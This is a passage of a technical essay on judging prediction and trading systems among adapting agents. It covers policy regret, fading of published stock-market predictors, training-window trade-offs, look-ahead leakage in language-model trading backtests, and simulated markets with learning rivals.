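Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the basic map has no memory, meaning that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. This assumption may be reasonable for a traffic forecast, but it is less reasonable for fraud detection, because bringing back last year's filter would not make criminals forget what they have learned since.

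The map also leaves out outside drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add it with a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time for reasons unrelated to the model, and αₜ is its share of the data at time t. If αₜ is 0.75, three quarters of the payments come from a source that the filter does not affect. Lee and Zrnic use the mixture mainly to study when repeated retraining can keep up, but it is also useful for stating the formal differences between the cases.

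| Case | Distribution of the data at time t |
|---|---|
| Fixed process | P, the same at all times |
| Outside drift | Pₜ |
| Reactive environment | D(θₜ), usually mixed with Pₜ |
| Adaptive competitor | Dₜ(θ₁, …, θₜ), which depends on every model so far and on what the competitor wants |

Criminals may be adapting to the bank's filter even if the bank hasn't changed it. Suppose the filter stays the same for six months and the pattern of fraud still shifts. The criminals may have spent those months working out how the filter behaves. The bank could easily miss this if it relies on the mixture formula, because D(θ) is constant when θ is constant, so the formula counts the whole shift as outside drift.

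### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Competitors with memory also undermine regret, a common measure of a learning system's performance. Regret is usually defined as the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action y, chosen in hindsight and repeated in every round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that this comparison is no longer meaningful when the opponent reacts to the system's actions.

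Let fₜ be the cost in round t, which may depend on all the actions x₁, …, xₜ taken so far. For a system that chooses its actions without randomness,

ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret changes the action in each round but keeps the history that the system actually produced. Policy regret also changes the history, so the opponent reacts to the alternative actions.

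In a game of 100 rounds, a system chooses between two actions, A and B, in each round. The first round carries no loss. If the system chooses A first, both actions carry a loss of 1 in each of the next 99 rounds, and if it chooses B first, both carry a loss of 0. A system that starts with A has a total loss of 99. After that start, no choice of later actions would have reduced the loss, so ordinary regret is 0. If the system had played B from the beginning, its total loss would have been 0, so its policy regret is 99.

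A system that made a ruinous first move therefore has a perfect score by the usual measure. Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm could even lower its ordinary regret by provoking the opponent, since this makes all the alternatives look equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. Scoring the fund's model by replaying recorded prices with different trades has the same problem, because those prices already reflect the market's reaction to the fund's actual trades.

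Policy regret is the right quantity to measure, but it is hard to keep low. Arora and colleagues proved that for any learning algorithm, some adaptive opponent can make the algorithm's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent only needs to punish the algorithm forever for making a likely first move, as in the example.

The result improves if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The algorithm can then hold each action for a batch of rounds longer than m and learn from the batch's average loss. Only the first m rounds of a batch reflect earlier actions. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds is at most about T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. If criminals reacted only to the last two weeks, the bank could keep each rule for ten weeks and get eight weeks of evidence unaffected by the previous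 rule. But real criminals may remember for years, and customers who have left may never come back.

### Does exploiting a pattern destroy it?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that capable systems normally provoke reactions of this kind. In their view, the more aggressively a system exploits regularities in past data, the faster other agents adapt and make those regularities obsolete. They call this the self-undermining property. Formally, a system has it if the change that most improves its performance on past data worsens its performance in deployment.

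The paper derives the property from four conditions: other agents respond to the system in the way that is best for them, their response changes smoothly as the system changes, the pattern the system exploits depends on the others behaving as they did before, and their adaptation harms the system. If their response is also strong enough, the harm outweighs the direct gain from exploiting the pattern more heavily.

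An invented example shows the two effects. The fund's records contain a pattern that earned £10,000 for every £1 million traded. For each £1 million the fund trades, rivals' adaptation lowers this rate by £2,000.

| Amount traded | Profit according to past data | Profit in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £10,000 | £8,000 |
| £2.5 million | £25,000 | £12,500 |
| £4 million | £40,000 | £8,000 |
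| £5 million | £50,000 | £0 |

Up to £2.5 million, trading more improves both the results on past data and real profits. Beyond that, it still improves the results on past data but reduces real profits. The property therefore depends on how far the fund exploits the pattern, and a small fund might never encounter it.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its conditions, and the derivation cannot show how often they hold. The most doubtful condition is that adaptation harms the system. When traders adopted the Black-Scholes formula, for example, it became more accurate. Trivedi and colleagues cite evidence that people who rely on satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way, and treat it as a sign of self-undermining. But these drivers don't make the system's routes any worse, so their reaction doesn't meet the definition of self-undermining. The search engine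 example fits better, because website owners study each new ranking method and adjust their pages to exploit it.

One objection is that a system could model how adaptive agents react. If the fund knew the £2,000 figure, it would stop at £2.5 million. On this view, adaptive agents make prediction harder but not different in kind, and more capable systems will eventually solve the problem.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why an AI system will not accurately predict how others respond to it. Past data cannot contain the response to a system that nobody has deployed before. Other agents may react to the prediction itself, and modeling that reaction leads to an endless regress. And there are too many people, institutions and algorithms to model together. They also object to using such predictions even if they were perfect, because they believe an open society should not let a system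 steer people without their participation.

The claim about reactions to predictions is too strong as a general rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem that Grunberg and Modigliani, and independently Simon, proved in the 1950s. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Suppose 90% of drivers would take a motorway they expected to be empty, and every 10 points of forecast traffic put off another 5% of drivers. A forecast that 60% will take the motorway then comes true, because it puts off 30% and leaves 60%.

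The theorem fails when a small change in the forecast can make the response jump. If everyone at El Farol trusted one forecast, all 100 people would come for any forecast below 60 and nobody would come for any other, so no forecast could be right. Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people respond to each forecast, and that response has to stay the same in the meantime.

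The number of participants is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because the fund only needs to know how much its rivals' combined reaction lowers its profit, which is a single number in the example. It does not need a model of each rival.

The strongest part of the reply is that past data do not show how others will respond to something new, but how much this matters depends on the size of the change. If the fund already trades £2 million, it can try £2.2 million and observe the response. But that trial would not show how the market would respond to £200 million, or to a thousand other funds using the same model. Opponents who study the system and adapt whenever it changes are even harder to predict, because an estimate of their response may be out of date as soon as the fund acts on it. The objection is therefore strongest for small changes to an established system, and the reply is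 strongest for large new deployments and determined opponents.

### Telling the cases apart

The team running a system can get evidence about the cause by comparing shadow and live running. In shadow running, the new model makes predictions but an existing model makes the decisions. If φ is the existing model and θ the new one, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's breakdown of the expected loss is

loss of θ when live = loss of θ in shadow + change in loss caused by deploying θ.

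In shadow, θ receives data from D(φ). Once it is live, it receives data from D(θ).

A before-and-after comparison would mix this change with any outside drift, so the bank should run the old and new filters at the same time. Suppose the new filter would have missed 300 frauds per 100,000 payments before launch. The bank divides its cards at random into two groups. The new filter decides on payments in one group and only scores them in the other, where the old filter still decides. After three months, the new filter misses 450 frauds per 100,000 payments where it decides and 350 where it only scores them. The rise from 300 to 350 looks like outside drift, and the remaining 100 look like a reaction to the filter.

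This reading could be wrong if criminals cannot tell which filter covers which card. Once they found a tactic that beat the new filter, they would use it on both groups, and the bank would mistake their reaction for outside drift. Dividing the cards by region, or by another characteristic that criminals can see, would reduce the problem but make the groups less alike. The bank also needs to find out whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, for instance by asking the customers.

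Accuracy can mislead in such comparisons. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital examples, a model predicts that a patient will need to come back, the hospital arranges extra care, and the patient stays well. The live model then looks less accurate because its prediction helped the patient. If a model predicts death and doctors withdraw treatment as a result, the patient's death makes the model look more accurate. Comparing harm is therefore safer than comparing correct predictions.

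Another test is to vary the scale of deployment at random. The fund could draw lots each month to decide whether to trade £1 million or £2 million. In the example above, it would earn £8,000 per million in the small months and £6,000 per million in the large ones, and could work out the reaction from these two figures. Without the lottery, it would probably trade more in calm months and could not separate its own effect from that of calm markets. Lee and Zrnic analyse learning methods that similarly make small changes to the deployed model to estimate how the data change in response. Their results are mathematical guarantees, not trials on a real system.

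This test is slow because monthly profits are noisy. If monthly profit per million has a standard deviation of £10,000, the fund would need about 390 months at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the £2,000 difference at the usual 5% significance level. Drawing lots separately for hundreds of shares would give it more comparisons, as long as their returns were largely independent.

A trial can also be too small or too short to provoke the reaction that matters. Criminals have little reason to study a filter that covers 1% of cards. Lucas's tax credit example shows that people may respond quite differently to a temporary change than to a permanent one, and Arora and colleagues' batches show why each setting has to last longer than the other side's memory. A fund can usually test most safely by trading on a smaller scale, but a bank that reduces its checks accepts more fraud during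 the test.

The team should also look for changes that follow its own actions, which requires a dated log of every new model, threshold and change of scale. A shift in fraud that began a month before the bank changed its filter is unlikely to be a response to that change, unless criminals knew in advance. There is much stronger evidence of a response if fraud shifts soon after each of several changes and the same shifts do not appear at other banks. It is hard to decide how long after a change to look for a response because, as Trivedi and colleagues note, algorithms can adapt in days while people and institutions may take months or years.

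Where a change occurs helps to show whether it comes from an adaptive competitor or an impersonal reaction. If fraudulent payments cluster just below £500 after the bank starts checking everything above it, someone has probably found the limit. The bank can also test for a competitor by switching a rule off and on again. Criminals who had already learned to evade the rule would probably respond faster the second time, while an environment without memory would respond the same way each time. A different response the second time does not prove that there is a competitor, since customers who have left the bank may also stay away.

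### What happens to published stock-market patterns

The largest test of this kind on real markets uses findings from academic journals. Researchers have published many features of companies that predicted which shares would do well. Each study's data end some time before it appears in print, so the pattern can be tested on new data from a period when most traders had not yet read about it. If the pattern's predictive power declines in this period, that suggests the original result was partly luck. A further decline after publication suggests that traders have reacted.

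McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, applied this reasoning to 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that it ranked best and betting against the fifth that it ranked worst. The average return was 0.582% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They estimated the effect of publication as the difference between these two declines, which is 32 percentage points of the original return.

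The percentages come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record. The simple averages, 0.402% before publication and 0.264% after it, give declines of 31% and 55%, which are closer together. The estimates also changed as the study grew. In a May 2013 draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated declines of about 10% and 35%.

McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, because some traders will have seen the research before it was published. Trading in the affected shares did increase before then. McLean and Pontiff also checked whether returns had fallen everywhere as trading became cheaper. When they removed effects common to all the predictors in a given month, the decline after publication was still 53%.

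Other evidence points more directly to traders. Investors traded the shares in these portfolios more often after publication. In the original data, they were already betting slightly more against the shares that a predictor ranked worst than against those it ranked best. After publication, this gap was about three times as large. A newly published predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors and stopped moving with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same funds had started to trade on all the published predictors. The decline in returns was larger for predictors with higher original returns. This fits the self-undermining argument, but returns that originally owed more to luck would also fall further.

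The reaction was slow. Returns stayed at roughly their pre-publication level for the first two years after publication, then fell further in the third and fourth. McLean and Pontiff warn that the yearly figures are imprecise, but a fund that checked for a reaction after a year might well have found none.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on whether publication causes a predictor's returns to fade. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory. For each of 173 published predictors, they selected the ratios that passed a simple statistical test over the same original period. After that period, the published predictors kept 52% of their original returns and the mechanically chosen ratios kept 50%, and the returns of both groups followed a similar pattern over time. Ratios that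 no journal had singled out faded about as much as the published predictors, so publication may not be the reason the published ones faded.

The strongest patterns that a mechanical search finds in data from 1963 to 1980 did not weaken on average between 1981 and 2004. After 2004, their returns were typically 20% to 50% of the original level. Chen and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier research, the rise of the internet and traders learning from academic papers. The dates fit both explanations, because journals published several of the same patterns between 1999 and 2004, shortly before the decline.

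The mechanical ratios are also an imperfect comparison group. Chen and colleagues found that the best of them reflect the same themes as the published research, such as investment, share issues and accruals (profits recorded but not yet received in cash). Traders acting on a published predictor would often have bought the same shares as someone following a similar unpublished ratio, weakening both. The similar timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison uses five-year moving averages, which make even a sudden drop look gradual.

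The two studies agree more on the size of the loss than on its cause. Someone who finds a pattern in old market data should expect roughly half the return to disappear. McLean and Pontiff's evidence on trading suggests that other investors probably cause some of that loss. But a fund could not count on secrecy to prevent it, because the ratios Chen and colleagues selected by computer faded slightly more than the published predictors.

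## Deciding how much past data can show

When the fund retrains its model, it has to decide how far back the training data should go. Five years of prices contain more evidence than six months, but some of that evidence is about conditions that have since ended. The bank faces the same trade-off when it uses old payments to argue that its filter is safe.

### Choosing the training window

Suppose the bank wants to know the current fraud rate for one type of payment, which it handles 1,000 times a month. The true rate is 2% and has been rising by 0.1 percentage points a month. The bank estimates the current rate by averaging over the most recent months. The table gives the resulting errors in percentage points.

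| Months of data | Typical error from chance | Error from outdated months | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Three months is the best window here. If the fraud rate had been constant, twelve months would have been better, because only the error from chance would remain.

The best window also depends on the model. A flexible model can capture complicated patterns, but it needs more data and so has to reach further into the past. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, proved a bound that combines these effects. With probability at least 1 − δ,

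excess error ≲ A + M²(r + log(1/δ)/n) + M² max TV(Pτ, Pₜ).

The excess error is how much worse the fitted model predicts than the best possible model for current conditions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". A is the excess error of the best model of the chosen type, such as the best straight line. The complexity r measures how easily models of that type fit random noise, n is the number of training observations, and M limits the size of returns and forecasts. Pτ is the distribution in an earlier period and Pₜ is the current one. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event.

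A more flexible model lowers A but raises r. A longer window lowers the middle term but can raise the last one, which depends on the most unusual period in the window. Because a single unusual month counts in full, the bound can be very pessimistic for long windows. A better proof could not eliminate the last term, however, because Capponi and colleagues show that if earlier distributions can be as far as V from the current one, every learning method has a worst-case error of at least the order of V.

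One illustration of the trade-off is a relation that is nearly a straight line, with a slope that changes by η each period. Ignoring constant factors, the best window of past data is η^(−1/2) periods for a linear model and η^(−3/5) for a flexible one that can also learn the slight curve. If η is 0.0001, the best windows are 100 and about 250 periods. If η is 0.01, they shrink to 10 and about 16, and the flexible model may no longer have enough usable data to learn the curve.

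Nobody knows the speed of drift in advance, so Capponi and colleagues also developed ATOMS, a method that chooses the model and the window together. Each month, it fits linear models and random forests (which average many decision trees) to windows from one month long to the whole history. It holds back a fifth of the trading days and compares the models in pairs on those days.

For each pair of models, ATOMS also chooses how many months of held-back data to use. It estimates their difference in error over a long window and over every shorter one. If the estimates differ by more than chance could explain, it treats the excess as evidence that the older months are out of date. It then uses the window with the smallest sum of estimated staleness and noise. A knockout tournament of these comparisons selects the final model. Capponi and colleagues prove that this model is nearly as good as the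 best choice in hindsight, apart from some extra error due to stale and limited data.

They tested ATOMS on 17 American industry portfolios, using 129 predictors. The table compares it with methods that judge models on a fixed number of past months. R² is the improvement over always forecasting a return of zero, and a perfect forecast would score 1.

| Period | ATOMS | 32 months | 128 months | All history |
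|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2016 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 1990 recession | 0.027 | 0.009 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| 2001 recession | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| 2007–2009 crisis | 0.041 | −0.001 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

Over the whole period, R² was 14% higher than with the best fixed window. The monthly Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, rose from 0.30 to 0.33. These gains are modest but would matter to a fund.

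The evidence that ATOMS helps most in recessions is weaker. Its lead was large only in the 1990 recession, which covers five months of the test. In the other two recessions, one of the fixed windows came within 0.002 of it. But the best fixed window differed each time, and a fund could not have known in advance which one to use. In the 2007–2009 crisis, the best one was the whole history, possibly because it included earlier crises. Using only recent data when conditions change is therefore not a reliable rule.

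ATOMS can adjust only after some data from the new conditions have arrived. It also assumes that the chosen model doesn't change the current distribution, so the model that performs best on held-back days may not be the best one if rivals react to its trades.

### When the next crisis will come

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies an environment that switches at random between calm and crisis. If π is the share of crisis periods in the training data and q is their share in deployment, then

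error in deployment − error on the training mix = (q − π)(R₁ − R₀),

where R₁ and R₀ are the model's error rates in crisis and in calm.

Suppose the bank's filter misjudges 5% of suspicious payments in calm months and 25% during a wave of new scams. If 5% of the suspicious payments in the training data come from such waves, the filter's average error on that data is 6%. If the share rises to 30% the next year, the average error rises to 11%, even though the filter's error rate in each condition hasn't changed.

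Poudel proves that if the training data contain only calm periods, the bank cannot remove all of the added risk by collecting more data from calm periods. This is because two very different kinds of crisis could follow the same calm records, and no learning method can prepare for both.

Poudel tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, training models on eight years of data and evaluating them on the next two. A risk penalty calculated with the actual share of crisis days in the test period correlated at 0.73 with the size of the change in error. When Poudel calculated the penalty from training data alone, the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

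The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks because Poudel calculated both the penalty and the change in error from the same difference in crisis shares, so they would tend to rise and fall together in any data. The 0.08 matters more for deciding whether to deploy, but it may be too discouraging. The estimate behind it used the probability that a crisis begins the next day, which is a poor guide to the share of crisis days over two years. A better forecast might improve the result somewhat, though eight years of data rarely contain enough crises to learn their timing.

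The bank can still use the formula without a forecast by trying several values of q. If the bank can tolerate an error rate of up to 10%, the filter in the example exceeds that limit once scam waves take up more than a quarter of the year. The bank can then judge whether that is plausible.

### How long it takes to confirm an edge

A fund could need centuries of data even if the market never changed. After τ years, an estimate of a strategy's annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 1/√τ. An advantage of ΔS over a known benchmark is therefore s standard errors above zero after about

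τ = (s/ΔS)² years.

Scholl and colleagues give a formula for how long it takes to confirm that one strategy outperforms another in a stationary market with independent, normally distributed returns. Buying and holding the S&P 500 has a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.5. A strategy with a ratio of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.1, so confirming it at two standard errors takes (2/0.1)² = 400 years of data. Recording prices every minute would not help, because the precision of an average return depends on how many years the record covers.

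An advantage of 1.0 would take only four years to confirm if it lasted. But suppose it falls steadily from 1.0 to zero over those four years as rivals copy the strategy. The average advantage after t years is then 1 − t/8, which is √t(1 − t/8) standard errors above zero. On average, this peaks at about 1.1 standard errors after two years and eight months, well short of two, even though the advantage was real and large at the start. If the fund requires two standard errors before trading, it will miss most short-lived opportunities, but a lower threshold would lead it to trade on many patterns that were only luck.

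### What a record without harm can show

The bank may care less about profit than about rare, serious harm, such as blocking a payment for urgent medical care. Suppose it tests a new rule on 3,000 past payments chosen at random and finds no such harm. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below roughly 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate after n harmless trials is about 3/n.

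This limit applies only to payments from the same distribution as the test. If the distribution in deployment is at a total variation distance of 0.02, the probability of any event, including harm, can be up to 0.02 higher. The limit becomes

3/3,000 + 0.02 = 0.021, or 2.1%.

More old data can reduce only the 0.1% part of the limit. With 30,000 harmless old payments the limit is 2.01%, and with a million it is still just above 2%. Far less data is needed from current conditions. About 143 harmless trials give the same 2.1% limit as the 3,000 old payments, and 300 give a limit of 1%.

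The 2.1% is a worst case, in which all the added probability falls on payments that the rule handles harmfully. Outside drift would produce this case only by bad luck. But if the harm is missed fraud and criminals control 2% of payments, they will try to produce it by sending the kinds of payments that the bank's rule misses.

Justifying the 0.02 is the difficult part, because old records cannot show how far the future will differ from them. Comparing old and new inputs measures part of the difference, but misses any change in how inputs relate to outcomes. The bank has to assume a value, explain why it is reasonable and check whether its conclusion still holds with a larger one.

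### Repeated selection and missing market impact

When someone runs many backtests, the best one can look excellent by chance. Suppose the fund tests 100 independent strategies on five years of prices and none has any real advantage. Each estimated Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, and the highest of the 100 will typically be about 1.1, more than twice the ratio for holding the S&P 500. Even with 20 years of prices, the highest would typically be about 0.56. Researchers call this backtest overfitting or data snooping.

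Setting aside a final test period helps only if nobody chooses another strategy after seeing the result. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) also lists some statistical corrections. One is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014. It compares a result with the best one that luck alone would be expected to produce in the same number of attempts. It therefore requires counting every attempt, including those that people abandoned without recording.

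The choice of shares and dates can inflate results in the same way. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that developers had tested several language-model trading systems on fewer than ten shares, over periods of less than a year. The paper re-examined two of these systems, FinMem and FinAgent, with a testing framework called FINSABER.

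FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla shares over about six months. When Li, Kim and colleagues tested FinMem on the same months, it scored 0.93 with one underlying model and 0.40 with another. They extended the tests to 2004–2024 and used fixed rules to choose shares from historical S&P 500 membership lists. These lists include companies that later failed or left the stock exchange, which a test on today's members would omit. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem.

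Both systems also did worse than buying and holding in years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20% and in years when it fell by at least 20%. Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that the systems are too cautious in good years and too aggressive in bad ones. There is little evidence for the conclusion about bad years, because 2008 seems to be the only year in the sample when the index fell that much.

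A backtest also assumes that the fund could have traded any amount at the recorded prices, so it leaves out crowding. Subtracting a commission does not solve this, because the commission does not depend on how far the order would have moved the price. FINSABER, for example, charges $0.0049 a share, with a minimum per order. Old prices also come from before rivals knew about a pattern, so they do not show how its return fades after publication.

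### Language models that have read about the test period

A careful backtest on 2018 withholds all later prices from the strategy. But a language model trained in 2024 may already have learned about those prices, and removing them from its input does not undo that. Li, Kim and colleagues did not correct for this leakage. Any leakage would have helped FinMem and FinAgent, which makes their poor results more convincing, but the study cannot show how much there was.

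*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading systems running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. It compared their results in two half-year periods, one before that date and one after, in which the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024). The systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

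Li, Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about prices and events between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores were between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question, so the models clearly remembered a great deal. In another test, the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the trading systems received, yet 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. The systems may have been recalling outcomes, but a system that makes little use of its inputs would behave the same way. Repeating the test on dates after October 2023 would help distinguish these explanations.

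A fall in returns between two periods can also have causes other than memory. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) had three standard language models trade five large technology shares during six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. Their returns relative to buying and holding fell by 15 to 22 percentage points between the two periods. The relative return of a simple rule that bought recent winners fell by only 2 points, which suggests that the models did worse because they could no longer rely on memory. But the relative return of a strategy that traded at random, without using memory, fell by 10 points. Some of the models' decline could therefore be due to chance, especially with so few shares.

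Benhenda also tested three commercial models designed to exclude information from after January 2020, and their relative returns rose slightly. *DatedGPT* (2026) likewise trains models only on text from before a fixed date. It compares their forecasts with those of versions also trained on later text, and finds that the later text gave its instruction-trained model a statistically clear gain. Training this way is the most direct remedy, but a fund that plans to deploy a different model still has to test that model.

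Li, Wang and Ma instead try to suppress the memory while a model is running. Their method, FINCAD, runs the model twice for each word it writes. One run receives the financial data. The other receives only the share's name, the date, the task and an instruction designed to bring out whatever the model remembers. FINCAD then combines the two sets of scores for possible next words:

adjusted scores = (1 + α) × scores with data − α × scores from memory.

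It increases α on dates when the model is unusually confident about a share without being given any data, since this confidence may come from having memorized what happened.

FINCAD reduced one model's backtested returns on five famous shares between 2010 and 2020 by 45% on average. The final value of a $100,000 investment in Nvidia dropped from about $1.09 million to $237,000. FINCAD raised the same model's returns in 2025, after its training data ended, by about 2%. It reduced a second model's backtested returns by 19% and left its 2025 returns unchanged. But FINCAD had set α to zero for that model on every day of 2025, so the unchanged returns show only that the correction switched off when it should.

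A more practical test is whether corrected backtests rank models in the right order. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between backtest results and 2025 results was 0.78 without a correction and 0.85 with FINCAD. Two simpler remedies did worse than no correction. Hiding company names lowered the correlation to 0.55, and strengthening the instruction not to use later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. A fund should therefore not assume that a firmly worded prompt solves the problem. Li, Wang and Ma tested only fairly small models, with one random seed, and say that FINCAD removes only part of the bias.

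### Live trading tests

Testing a model on days that have not happened yet rules out this kind of leakage. Several groups have done this with simulated money and real prices. *AI-Trader* (2025) let six models trade American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and left them to find their own information. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) used American shares and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. It found that models with high scores on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, were not necessarily better traders. *When Agents Trade* (2025) had run daily trades for two months when it appeared, and mentions an earlier test that lasted only 24 days.

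*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as traders from 13 April to 13 May 2026: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Each account started with $10,000, and the models could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares, making a decision every four hours. The models traded in several set-ups, including one with a large choice of tools and one with explicit trading rules.

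With the trading rules, the five models earned between 3.1% and 5.8% over the month. These returns are almost no evidence of which model trades best. By the formula above, a one-month test has a standard error of about 3.5 in annual Sharpe ratio, so only an advantage of about 7 would reach two standard errors. A two-month test would need an advantage of about 5. The ranking by return was correspondingly unstable, with pairs of models swapping places 21 times in the set-up with many tools.

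Zhao and colleagues also scored how well the models used their tools, and no pair of models swapped places in that ranking. But a stable score does not necessarily help predict profit. Grok 4.20, for example, had the lowest tool score and the highest return. The tool scores also relied partly on marks from another language model.

A month of trading is much more informative about conduct, because every decision can break a rule. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each earned about 5.7% or 5.8%, but they scored 0.68 and 0.88 on an automatic check of the hard trading limits. A fund that looked only at returns would have considered them equally good. Many of GPT-5.4's breaches came from miscalculating how large a holding would be after a trade. If a model had made the month's about 180 decisions without a breach, that would have been evidence that its underlying breach rate was below roughly 1.7%, assuming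 the decisions were independent.

Longer tests would give better evidence about profit, but confirming even an advantage of 1.0 would take four years, and developers usually replace their models long before then. Li, Wang and Ma point out that long backtests overlap with the data a model was trained on, while the period after its training is too short. Trading more assets helps only if their returns are largely independent, which they often aren't in a crisis.

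Simulated money also leaves the problem of market impact unsolved. The agents in *LiveMACE* traded at real prices but sent no orders to the market, so their trades could not move those prices, and no rival could notice the trades and adapt to them.

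## Testing the system among other agents that adapt

A simulated market can include other traders' reactions to a model's orders, which recorded prices leave out. The fund puts its model into a market with other trading programs, lets the price depend on everyone's orders, and observes what happens as the other programs learn. Trivedi and colleagues call this a dynamic evaluation, because the situations the system faces depend on how other agents respond to its policy. They call a test static if its situations are the same whichever system takes it. A backtest is still static if the fund broadens it by adding the crashes of 1987 and 2008.

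### Building the test

The fund first chooses the other agents. It needs the kinds of trader it will meet, such as value investors, trend followers and market makers (firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell). It also needs copies of its own model, because other funds may be using something similar. Trivedi and colleagues require these agents to adapt strategically. A rival whose settings drift at random makes the market less predictable, but it doesn't search for the fund's Monday orders.

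The fund must also decide how the rivals learn and how often. Learning speed alone could move the Santa Fe market from calm to turbulence, so rivals that update hourly, weekly and quarterly are all worth trying. Another choice is how far ahead they think. A rival could respond to what the fund does now, or to how it expects the fund to answer that response, and so on. Any workable test has to stop this chain somewhere, and Trivedi and colleagues consider where to stop it an important choice.

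Prices can come from a simulated exchange or from a simple rule such as Farmer's, in which an order's effect on the price depends on the market's liquidity. Calibration means choosing values, such as liquidity, that make the simulated market resemble a real one. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) proposes fitting eight parameters to eight statistics from real trading. These include volatility and the effect of an order on the price, measured in ordinary times and in the most volatile 5% and 1% of periods.

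A model with eight free parameters can often reproduce eight statistics, so the fund should check whether the simulation also reproduces statistics that weren't used to calibrate it. The calibration mainly covers how prices form. Qiu and Han take the traders' learning rates and attitudes to risk from earlier research, although these could matter most for studying how rivals adapt.

One run shows only one of the ways the market could go. If the fund accepts a 1% risk of losing more than 10% in a quarter, the 3/n rule says it needs about 300 simulated quarters without a loss that large to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. It needs 300 for each combination of competitors and learning speed, so four mixes at three speeds require 3,600 quarters. That takes little computation if the rivals follow simple rules, but a lot if each of them is a language model.

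When the fund varies the mix, it should change one thing at a time. Qiu and Han test whether similar traders make a market fragile by making the traders more alike while keeping the average of their settings the same. If the average also changed, the market might become fragile because the traders were bolder on average, and Qiu and Han could wrongly attribute the fragility to their similarity.

The score also depends on when the fund measures it. Rivals have hardly begun to learn in the first simulated week, and after a year they may have settled into a stable pattern, or equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues ask developers to state which equilibrium a score refers to, and to make scores comparable across runs, systems and groups of opponents. The months before any equilibrium also matter, because the fund's loss limit is quarterly.

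Trivedi and colleagues think that no existing test meets all their requirements. Running a simulation more times also cannot show whether its agents respond as real ones would. The faulty mutation step in the Santa Fe market gives more reason to doubt that they do.

### FinEvo

*FinEvo* puts several of these ideas into practice. It describes its market as having 20 types of trader but lists only 18. Three of those follow price patterns, and five compare the price with an estimate of what the share is worth. Three use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. Three forecast prices with neural networks, and four run on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Noise traders and market makers trade alongside them.

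All the traders send orders to a simulated exchange that matches buyers with sellers at the best available price, so any order can move the market. Some traders keep learning during the day. News comes either from an artificial schedule or from real headlines. The researchers ran each setting 128 times with different random draws.

Every five simulated minutes, capital moves between the strategies. If xₖ is the share of strategy k, its new share is

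(1 − μ) × xₖ exp(βVₖ + γσₖξₖ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(βVⱼ + γσⱼξⱼ) + μmₖ.

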